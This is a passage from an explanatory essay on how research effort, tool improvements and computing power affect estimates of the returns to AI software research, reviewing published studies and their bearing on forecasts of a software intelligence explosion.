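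Whether a tool counts as "outside" also depends on which industries AI has started to automate. A better processor comes from outside AI software research, but AI may also speed up the research that goes into processors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, software research is fully automated, along with just 5% of tasks in the other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, so the model stops being realistic before then. Tools from other sectors can be part of the feedback in this model, but the process is broader and probably slower than a software intelligence explosion on fixed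 hardware, because it involves building new chips.

### The link that past data leave out

If tools were already part of a feedback loop, why didn't AI progress take off when people were doing the research? In the example with tool feedback, the total elasticity of discovery before automation is:

1 − β + λψ = 1 − 1.25 + 0.29 = 0.04

A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency (A) therefore raised discovery by only 0.04%. After full automation, the same rise increases discovery by 1.04%, because a higher A now increases the number of researchers as well as the quality of their tools. The whole difference comes from λ, which is 1 here.

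The old feedback loop from better tools was weak. If the number of human researchers had stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would have taken 1.95 times as long as the last, compared with 2.38 times as long without that feedback. Better tools slowed the decline, but steady progress still depended on hiring. Chan and colleagues point out that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better computer chips running better software for designing chips. Such a loop can exist for decades without producing self-sustaining acceleration.

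An estimated r above 1 is consistent with all of this. It measures how much efficiency rose relative to a growing workforce. It doesn't directly measure the link from better software to more researchers, because that link didn't exist for most of the period. Forecasters add it when they assume that labour grows with A. If past returns contain a partial self-improvement loop, that loop is the 0.29 from tools in this example, and full automation adds feedback more than three times as strong.

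If a coding assistant's help counts as labour, then software already supplied some of the field's effort before automation, and the elasticity of effort with respect to A was 0.29. Full automation raises that elasticity to 1 rather than adding 1 to it. The total elasticity therefore ends at 0.75, where progress slows down, rather than 1.04, where it would speed up.

### Which tool gains would carry over

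One way to classify a tool is to imagine replacing it with its version from five years earlier for a team of AI systems doing research, while leaving the systems unchanged. If they slow down as much as human researchers would have, the tool's whole gain for humans carries over to them. If they don't slow down at all, the tool was doing something they can do themselves.

A faster numerical library passes this test fairly clearly. When an AI system trains a small model, the same chips have to do the same arithmetic as when a person trains it, so slower kernels mean fewer experiments. Automatic differentiation probably passes too. An AI system could work out the derivatives for each new network by hand, but this would take computing power away from research.

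Much of the gain from tools that make work easier for people may disappear when AI does the research. PyTorch gave up some speed for convenience, which an AI researcher may not need if it can read a badly organised program in seconds. It might prefer faster, more rigid software. Clear plots and helpful error messages may also matter less to it. But AI researchers may get more out of some tools than people did. A person can keep track of only a few automated searches at a time, while thousands of AI researchers could each run one.

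Coding assistants mostly fail the test, at least when they help by writing code, finding bugs and looking things up. But the same underlying model may improve other tools in ways that do carry over. When a language model writes a faster kernel, AI researchers would supply the saved labour anyway, but the kernel keeps running faster. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent produced a 23% faster kernel for training Gemini. The tool term should exclude the weeks of expert effort the agent saved but include the saved running time.

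A forecaster can treat past growth in a tool as part of the future feedback only if the tool would help automated researchers and would also keep improving as AI software improves. A tool that meets only the first condition can help a great deal and still add nothing to acceleration. For example, automated researchers would certainly be slower without compilers, but a compiler of constant quality only raises the level of progress and doesn't make each doubling shorter than the last.

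### When a bonus for tools counts them twice

Whether a forecast should include AI systems building their own tools as an extra source of acceleration depends on how the study behind the forecast counted past effort.

If the study counted only people as research input, its measured r already includes the effect of past tool growth. Suppose a forecaster takes the measured value of 1.04, infers a difficulty parameter of 0.96, and then adds a tool feedback of 0.29 on top of the growing number of AI researchers. This counts the tool feedback twice, once by making ideas look easier to find and again by making AI researchers more productive. The total elasticity becomes 1.33, so each doubling would take only 80% as long as the last, compared with 97% in the correct calculation.

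If the study adjusted effort for better tools, its estimate is 0.8 and excludes the feedback. The forecaster then has to add the feedback back for any tools that would keep improving and help AI researchers. The table shows the combinations, again assuming the first doubling takes a month.

| What the study counted as past effort | Does the forecast add tool feedback? | Months for ten doublings | When the forecast is right |
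|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | No | 9 | Tools improved with AI software and their help carries over |
| Researchers and tool quality | Yes | 9 | Tools improved with AI software and their help carries over |
| Researchers and tool quality | No | 25 | Tools stop improving, or AI researchers already supply their help |
| Researchers only | Yes | 4 | Never, because it counts past tool growth twice |

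Double counting can also happen without an explicit bonus. If the past improvement in tools in the first row of the table was really the labour of coding assistants, that labour is counted both in the measured r and in the number of AI researchers. The forecast is then 9 months for progress that takes 25.

A simple way to check for double counting is to follow one improvement through the whole calculation. The assistants' labour is counted twice. A faster kernel also raised r in the historical data, but the number of AI researchers in the forecast doesn't account for how long each experiment takes, so leaving the kernel in r may count it only once.

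Forethought's 2025 analysis by Eth and Davidson measures effort by the number of human researchers and has no separate term for tools in its model of automation, so it belongs in the first row. It is roughly right if most past tool growth came from better AI software or from AI researchers' own engineering, but it overestimates acceleration to the extent that this growth came from chip makers or from assistants' labour. For data that end before assistants became useful, improvements from outside AI research, such as better chips, are the bigger concern.

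### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues organise the same problem with a diagram. Each arrow connects a cause to an effect, and its strength is an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop to get the loop's strength, then add the strengths of the loops to get the total elasticity of discovery with respect to A.

Their basic model of self-improvement has two. One runs from existing ideas directly to new ideas. It covers everything about a higher level of algorithmic efficiency that makes the next improvement easier or harder, while holding AI capabilities and human labour fixed. The other runs from ideas to AI capabilities and then to new ideas, as when a better training method produces a better model and the model helps with research. They call this the core feedback loop. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

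(ideas → ideas) + (ideas → AI capabilities → ideas) > 1

They report that the elasticity for the first loop alone has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI also find this loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

The illustrative example fits this diagram, but better tools can go in either loop. Tools such as faster training code belong in the direct loop from ideas to ideas, because a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute that experiments need whether or not any AI system is intelligent enough to help. With these tools included, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − 1.25 + 0.29 = 0.04, and the loop through AI capabilities has a strength of 0 before automation. Full automation raises the second loop's strength to 1, for a total of 1.04.

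Coding assistants belong in the loop through AI capabilities. The direct loop is then 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so higher efficiency by itself slows further discovery. The loop through capabilities contributes 0.29 before automation, which brings the total to 0.04, the same as with the faster training code. After automation, that loop rises to 1 if the assistants' help was labour, and the total is only 0.75. Two fields with the same history and the same past total elasticity end up on opposite sides of the threshold because their tools worked through different loops.

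For estimation, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product:

return to research × response of effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the elasticity of discovery to effort, divided by 1 minus the strength of the direct loop. Any tool feedback in the direct loop therefore raises the return. In the example with faster training code, the return is 1/(1 − 0.04) = 1.04, which equals the measured r. With coding assistants, the return is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If full automation makes effort rise one for one with efficiency, the other two factors multiply to 1, and the return alone determines the outcome.

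The second and third factors are meant to contain everything that AI capabilities do for research, so the return to research should exclude it. But researchers estimate the return by dividing efficiency growth by effort growth. If their measure of effort leaves out past help from AI systems, the estimated return includes some of that help, which is then counted twice.

### Counting tools by what they cost

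Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure the growth of research effort as a weighted average of the growth of three inputs: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with research. Each input's weight is its share of research spending.

Spending shares make sense as weights if a developer spends its money well. If an extra dollar on experiments would produce more research than an extra dollar on salaries, the developer should move money from salaries to experiments until the last dollar produces the same amount in each. At that point, an input that takes up 20% of spending has an elasticity of 0.2, so 1% more of it raises total effort by 0.2%. If the developer gets this wrong, the shares still reflect what its managers believe about the value of each input.

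In a hypothetical laboratory, staff make up 80% of research spending and grow at 0.50 a year. Computing power and other paid tools make up the remaining 20% and grow at 1.25 a year. Effort then grows at:

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.65 a year

If efficiency grows at 0.52 a year, the estimated return is 0.8. For a laboratory like this, counting paid tools as inputs would remove all the distortion in the earlier example. The forecaster would still have to decide which of those inputs would keep growing after automation.

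Another way to reach the same figure is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. This would avoid measuring each input separately. However, Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. There is also no public data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort triples each year.

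The larger difficulty is that tools can improve without any change in spending on them. A laboratory pays nothing for PyTorch, so PyTorch has a spending share of zero, and no improvement in it can raise measured effort. If a company buys the same number of coding assistant subscriptions at the same price as last year but gets a much better model, measured effort also stays flat while researchers get more done. A price index could fix this by treating the better assistant as a price cut, but someone would first have to decide how much better it is.

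For free frameworks, the omission may do little harm. Their improvement stays in the estimated return, which is where it belongs if AI researchers would keep improving the frameworks and benefiting from them. The omission does more harm for AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as the computing power spent on running it, multiplied by a factor for how capable the model is. Their formula for past effort growth includes the computing power but not the capability factor, so past gains in capability are counted in the return to research, and the forecast then counts the effect of capabilities a second time. They list separating quality from quantity, for both data and computing power, as future work.

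The size of the error depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI. The cited estimates imply that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's score based on many benchmarks, is worth roughly 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If models gain ten points in a year and running them takes up 5% of research spending, the formula would miss 0.08 to 0.15 of effort growth per year. The upper end is as large as the tool growth in the illustrative example. At a spending share of 0.5%, the error would be a tenth as large and hardly worth correcting.

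That share was probably tiny in the years that most estimates of r cover, but it has been rising quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. Estimates of r that include 2026 will need to account for the quality of those assistants, which matters much less for estimates that stop in 2023.

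## What did the published estimates count as research effort?

Most of the main published estimates of r measure research effort by counting authors or papers, and none adjusts it for the quality of researchers' tools. The table gives the data behind each estimate. In the table, "solvers" are programs that solve standard types of mathematical problem.

| Study and field | Years | Measure of efficiency | Measure of effort | r (interval) | Tools, computing power or AI help counted? |
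|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 2013–2024 | Computing time for a given playing strength | Tests of new code per day | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Partly, through the number of tests |
| Same, computer vision | 2012–2022 | Computing power to train to a given accuracy | Authors | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | No |
| Same, reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Experience needed to learn Atari games | Authors | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | No |
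| Same, satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | Solving speed | Authors | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | No |
| Same, linear programming | 1998–2018 | Solving speed | Authors | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | No |
| Eth and Davidson, algorithms in general | Workforce data for 1970–2014 | Running time on large problems | Programming jobs and computing degrees | About 4 (none given) | No |
| Same, AI software | Mixed | Efficiency plus other software gains | Mostly authors | 1–4, or 0.5–2 on fixed hardware | Computing power, in the lower range |
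| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | 2012–2022 | Vision efficiency, then adjusted | Authors | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Computing power only |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | About 2012–2023 | Computing power for training | Papers | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Only if they led to more papers |
| Same, computer vision | About 2012–2022 | Computing power for training | Papers | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Only if they led to more papers |
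| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, frontier AI | 2012–2025 | Mostly the cost of running a model | Staff at leading companies since late 2022 | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | No |

All of these intervals except the one for satisfiability solvers include 1 or come very close to it. Uncounted improvements in tools raise the measured r in every row, but by very different amounts.

### Chess: counting experiments

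The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with many contributors. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Stockfish's developers had also measured how many Elo points the program gains from extra computing time, so the study could convert a higher rating into a saving in computing time. A gain of about 99 points counts as one doubling of efficiency.

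The study measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, a shared system for checking whether a change makes the program stronger. If faster processors let a developer run twice as many tests, measured effort doubles. The count doesn't reflect tools that help developers think of better changes or learn more from each test. Such tools still raise measured r, but probably by less than in a study that counts people.

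The data don't show that r falls below 1 once a study counts tools properly. For Stockfish, the same measure of effort gives an r of 2.4 or 0.83, depending on the method. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. Fitting the Jones law to the whole series gives 0.83, with λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Division is exact only in balanced growth and can be badly wrong when λ is small. Most of the other estimates use division or come out close to it, so the same problem may affect them.

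Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the others because the data are much better, good enough to show that testing and progress are related (p = 0.004). But the study doesn't correct for causation in the other direction, such as developers running more tests whenever they have promising ideas.

### Vision, reinforcement learning and solvers: counting authors

In the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress. They began with a broad range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 38, and narrowed it using that rate and the growth in the number of authors. The author counts came from OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

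Some of the rates of progress are rough too. A satisfiability solver looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for these solvers from a paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with Moore's law, the observation that chips roughly double in capacity every two years. Linear programming, a method for problems such as finding the cheapest schedule, became nine times as efficient over 20 years.

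An author count leaves out tools entirely. It also treats someone who contributed to a single paper as equal to a full-time researcher.

These fields provide little evidence about tools made by AI. The solver data end in 2018 and the reinforcement learning data in 2019, before coding assistants were in use. Stockfish's data run to 2024, so only the last few years overlap with the use of those assistants. More basically, a stronger chess program can't write code for its successor, and a faster satisfiability solver isn't much help to someone designing the next one. Feedback from the product to the researchers' tools is therefore close to zero in these fields, whereas a better language model can help to build the next one. The chess and solver data show how quickly people made progress with tools that mostly came from elsewhere.

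### How Forethought adjusted the early values

Eth and Davidson used these 2024 estimates as their starting point in March 2025. They also did a rough check on algorithms in general, using a survey of many types of algorithm that had found a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. For effort, they used American data from 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold, and master's degrees 20-fold. They summarised this as growth of around 7% a year, which gives a ratio of algorithmic improvement to effort growth of 4.

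They rightly advise taking this value with "an especially large grain of salt". Counting jobs alone, which grew by 5.8% a year, would raise r to almost 5. Most programmers never design a new algorithm, so the number who do may have grown at a quite different rate.

Programming tools also improved a lot over those 44 years, which makes the estimate too high. But tools alone probably can't explain a value as high as 4. For the corrected value to be 1, tools would have had to make programmers about 21% more productive every year, or more than 4,000 times as productive by the end. Computing power did grow by that much, so it is a more serious problem for this estimate than better editors and compilers.

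Eth and Davidson's best guess of r for AI software, 1 to 4, includes upward adjustments for progress that the efficiency data miss. One is for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it for particular tasks, and another is for new capabilities. They think each could raise r by up to a factor of two. Several AI researchers had told them that GitHub Copilot roughly doubled their programming productivity, but Eth and Davidson did not adjust research effort to account for this.

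Davidson and Houlden revised the estimate in August 2025. They started with the vision value of 1.4 and made five changes:

| Reason for the change | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
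| Returns would get worse as software approached its limits | 1.2 |

None of the five changes accounts for better tools. Each change effectively multiplies the previous value, so any error in the original 1.4 carries through to the final estimate. If uncounted tools had inflated the 1.4 by 20%, correcting for them would lower the final estimate from 1.2 to 1.0. In the vision data, tools that improved by about 14% a year would be enough to cause that inflation.

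Davidson and Houlden first adjust their estimate by converting better models into extra researchers, which is speculative. Without any credit for capabilities, their range is 1 to 2. That range also leaves out their later discounts for fixed hardware and worsening returns, so it isn't a more cautious estimate overall.

### Language models: counting papers

Ho and Whitfill, also in 2025, counted papers instead of authors, partly because more productive researchers tend to write more papers. They re-estimated r for computer vision and added an estimate for language models.

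Paper counts include some of the benefit of better tools. If a new framework lets a team finish three papers a year instead of two, measured effort rises by half. Paper counts don't include the benefit of tools that make each paper better, and this omission raises measured r. If pressure to publish leads researchers to divide the same work into more papers, measured effort grows too fast and measured r is too low. The change from counting authors to counting papers coincided with a fall in the vision estimate from 1.44 to 1.26, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

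Ho and Whitfill are quite critical of their own data, which counts papers about language models and so leaves out relevant work in other fields. For example, the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip past parts of the network. Work in computer vision heavily inspired that idea. But adding every vision paper would bring in many that have nothing to do with language models.

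The output data also consist of a single average growth rate, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They suspect that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of effort based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. This combined input grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year, while efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is roughly 0.96. The measure misses ideas that OpenAI took from academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing power grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

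### Frontier companies: counting staff

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, moved further from the early method. The paper mainly measures how much compute a trained model needs to run, because this determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. It measures research effort by staff growth at leading AI companies. Staff grew at 0.85 a year at OpenAI and about 0.88 across a group of leading laboratories, so Tadepalli used 0.86.

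The efficiency growth of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Dividing each of them by 0.86 shows how much the choice matters:

| Evidence of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Weight | r from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing hardware gains, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
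| Computing power to train vision models, 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one about running models, but it relies on a few open models over a short period. The last estimate is so low because most of the measured gains came from changes that help large models more than small ones. Chan and colleagues argue that a proper measure should combine the efficiency of training and running models, and note that nobody yet knows how similar the returns are for training and running.

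The years don't match either. Three of the efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012, but the staff figures begin in late 2022, when hiring was unusually fast. If efficiency grew at a different rate after 2022, the ratio is wrong even if every number in it is accurate.

Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research effort during this period, so staff growth is close to effort growth. This assumption is reasonable for 2023 but harder to defend for late 2025, when the price data end, because AI systems were by then writing much of the code at some frontier companies. Any help that the staff count leaves out makes measured r too high.

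### Counting research spending

Bloom and colleagues used a different measure of effort in their 2020 study. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Suppose a company spends $6 million on research salaries and $4 million on computers, and a skilled researcher costs $200,000. Dividing total spending by that salary gives a measured effort of 50 researchers, although the company employs only 30. Measured effort rises the following year if the company spends more on computers, but stays at 50 if it spends the same amount and gets computers that are twice as fast. As with spending shares, a better free framework also doesn't raise measured effort.

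The missing improvements still raise measured r, but by less than they would with a headcount if spending on tools is growing faster than staff. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of r is about 0.32. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while measured research effort grew by 5.15% a year.

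The wage data are also a problem because Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and a typical graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Wage-adjusted spending is a more complete measure of what researchers use, but not necessarily a reliable measure of effort.

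Nobody has applied exactly this method to frontier AI. The closest figure in Tadepalli's paper uses Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate of 1.15 for staff and computing power. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by that rate lowers r to 0.80.

### How much could uncounted tools change the estimates?

Suppose tools from outside AI software made researchers 5% more productive every year, and none of the studies counted this. To account for it, the table adds 0.05 to the growth of effort. The table uses simple division throughout, so some values are higher than the central estimates above.

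| Field | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of counted effort per year | Measured r by division | r with 5% tool growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, authors | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 0.35 | 0.08 | 4.17 | 2.60 |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 0.89 |
| Algorithms in general | 0.28 | 0.07 | 4.00 | 2.33 |
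| Frontier AI, company staff | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The estimate for linear programming falls below the threshold for acceleration, and the estimate for satisfiability solvers drops by more than a third, because the number of researchers in both fields grew slowly. The frontier estimate barely changes because hiring there was fast.

Tools for AI research could easily have improved by more than 5% a year. Within about a decade, researchers went from writing their own GPU code to using mature frameworks. If tools improved by 20% a year, a continuous rate of 0.18, the vision estimate would fall to 1.13 and the frontier estimate to 0.88. These corrections are right only for tools that would stop improving, or stop helping, after automation.

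### Errors that may push the other way

Other mistakes in the data can make measured r too low, and some could be larger than the effect of tools.

Whose work to count is probably the most important choice for the frontier estimate. Leading companies have grown much faster than the wider field. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. If all of them contributed equally to frontier software, r would be about 4.4 instead of 1.07. That is surely too high, since many of them work on unrelated products, and a method from a small academic project may not work in a frontier model. But companies also use outside research, so counting only their own staff probably overstates how fast total effort grew.

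Tadepalli also calculates which parameter contributes most to the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the growth of research effort would remove only 11%. However, the range used for effort growth is 0.64 to 1.15 a year, far above the sector-wide rate of about 0.21, so 11% may well understate how much the choice of effort measure matters.

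Average researcher quality could also have changed. When a field doubles its staff every year, later hires may be less productive than earlier ones. If so, a headcount overstates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too low. If average quality fell by 5% a year, this would cancel the effect of the 5% tool improvement in the table. But the leading companies have attracted some of the best researchers from universities and from each other, so their average quality could have risen. None of these studies measures researcher quality.

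Efficiency data can understate or overstate algorithmic progress. They mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, which makes r too low. They can also include progress that didn't come from algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most software progress, and that much of the rest may come from a few changes that work best at large scale. If people outside the research field produced the better data, for instance by writing and checking examples, their work should also count as research effort. Leaving it out inflates r, just as leaving out a better tool does.

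### Did any study separate tool quality?

None of these studies measured tool quality separately. The test count for Stockfish comes closest, but a higher count could reflect either better tools or developers working longer hours.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* defines research effort as a combination of labour and computing power for research. This improves on headcounts by including extra chips, but it does not separately count a better framework running on the same chips.

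Someone could measure tool quality directly by giving researchers the same task with the tools of 2012, 2017 and 2022 and recording how long they took. This would show how much the tools helped with that task, although many current tasks would be practically impossible with the older tools. Historical data alone are unlikely to settle the question, because the number of researchers, the quality of their tools and the computing power for their experiments all grew together.

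## How much past software progress depended on growing computing power?

Processors improved more than any other tool that AI researchers use, mostly thanks to the chip industry. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from a decade of Moore's law at about 32-fold. It also cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to more than a million-fold in a decade. Most of that growth must therefore have come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

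A software intelligence explosion would have neither source of growth. If growing computing power was responsible for a large part of past software progress, most published values of r are too high for a forecast that holds hardware fixed.

### What researchers do with more computing power

Researchers can rarely work out in advance whether a change to a neural network will help, so they train one model with the change and one without, then compare the two. More computing power lets them test more ideas and use larger models in the tests. Model size matters because an algorithm that suits a small model may be a bad choice for a much larger one. Some methods also help large models a lot but small ones only a little, so their value is hard to discover without enough computing power.

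Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculate that only 9.6% of that money went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

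The estimate is rough. Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the total includes a projection for the end of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

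Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2025, and reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power of all kinds in 2026. Spending on this scale suggests that managers think experiments are worth a lot. It doesn't show how much progress would slow if experimental compute stopped growing, and recent history is little help because spending kept rising.

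### Eth and Davidson's correction for fixed hardware

In their 2025 analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. The adjustment is a rough judgement, not a calculation. One reason for lowering it is that past researchers could keep running more and larger experiments, and software gains might dry up without them. Another is that each new scale of hardware offered new easy discoveries, because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. On fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scale.

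Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power, so they don't cut r further. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If somebody could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment once the answer is clear. Some improvements also need little computing power to test, such as better prompts or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Eth and Davidson would choose a higher r if such improvements can produce a lot of progress, and a lower one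 if progress requires large experiments.

The argument that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments works well when the model being tested stays the same, but less well at the frontier. Suppose a company has 300 units of computing power for experiments, and its best model takes 100 units to train, so it can run three full-scale experiments. If its researchers double algorithmic efficiency, matching that model takes 50 units, and the company could run six experiments on models of that quality. But it will probably use the full 100 units to train a better model. A full-scale experiment on that model also takes 100 units, so the company can still run only three.

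In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu make this point algebraically by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the frontier model. Better algorithms make both go further by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Learning from small models raises the number of useful experiments, but that number would keep rising only if AI researchers got steadily better at it. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, the company can run 3,000 instead of three, and it can still run only 3,000 after its algorithms improve.

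However, training runs grew about fourfold a year in the past, so companies needed about four times as much research compute each year just to run the same number of full-scale experiments. If the number of full-scale experiments never rose much, its growth can't explain much of past software progress. On fixed hardware, training runs would stop growing too, and the company in the example could still run three experiments. The need for full-scale experiments is therefore a weaker reason to lower r than it first appears, and the loss of easy discoveries at each new scale is a stronger one. A constant number of experiments could still limit how much a huge AI workforce speeds up progress, depending on whether extra researchers can make up for the lack of additional experiments.

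### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

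Whitfill and Wu combine labour, L, and research compute, K, with a standard formula. If both have equal weight, it reads:

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes effort = √(KL). The table shows how effort changes from a starting point of one unit of each input.

| Change | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
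| 100 times the labour | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| A million times the labour | 250,500 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 100 times the labour and the computing power | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the workforce has a similar effect in all three cases, so a company can learn little from ordinary hiring about which case it is in. With a million times the labour, the effects differ enormously. When σ is 0.5, effort can never more than double, because the researchers run out of computing power to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this kind of bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, though. At σ = 0.83, where the inputs are still complements, the same formula allows effort to rise up to 32-fold.

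To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year they estimated staff numbers, wages, research compute and the price of renting GPUs. They then looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, depends on how computing power is measured. Using raw computing power as the input gives 2.58, so researchers and computing power are strong substitutes. Using the number of frontier-scale experiments gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

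The two results conflict because calculations became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If its price is measured per calculation, it became cheaper relative to staff, which suggests that companies were replacing staff with computing power. But frontier models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to staff. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on computing power even as its price rose, which suggests they couldn't easily replace it with staff.

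We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other research computing in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

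The result for raw computing power also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when computing prices are calculated differently. The frontier-experiment result stays close to or below zero in these checks. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

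The conditions for a software intelligence explosion depend on how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. If the two are substitutes (σ above 1), r must be above 1, as in the basic calculation. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research effort must be above 1. If they are complements (σ below 1), Whitfill and Wu's model accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since progress could then have taken off with a constant number of human researchers.

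All of these conditions assume that better algorithms don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would grow together, as in the last row of the table, and the condition would be r above 1 for any σ. Whether better algorithms let experiments run on less compute therefore matters at least as much as whether researchers can replace experiments.

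### Algorithms that pay off at scale

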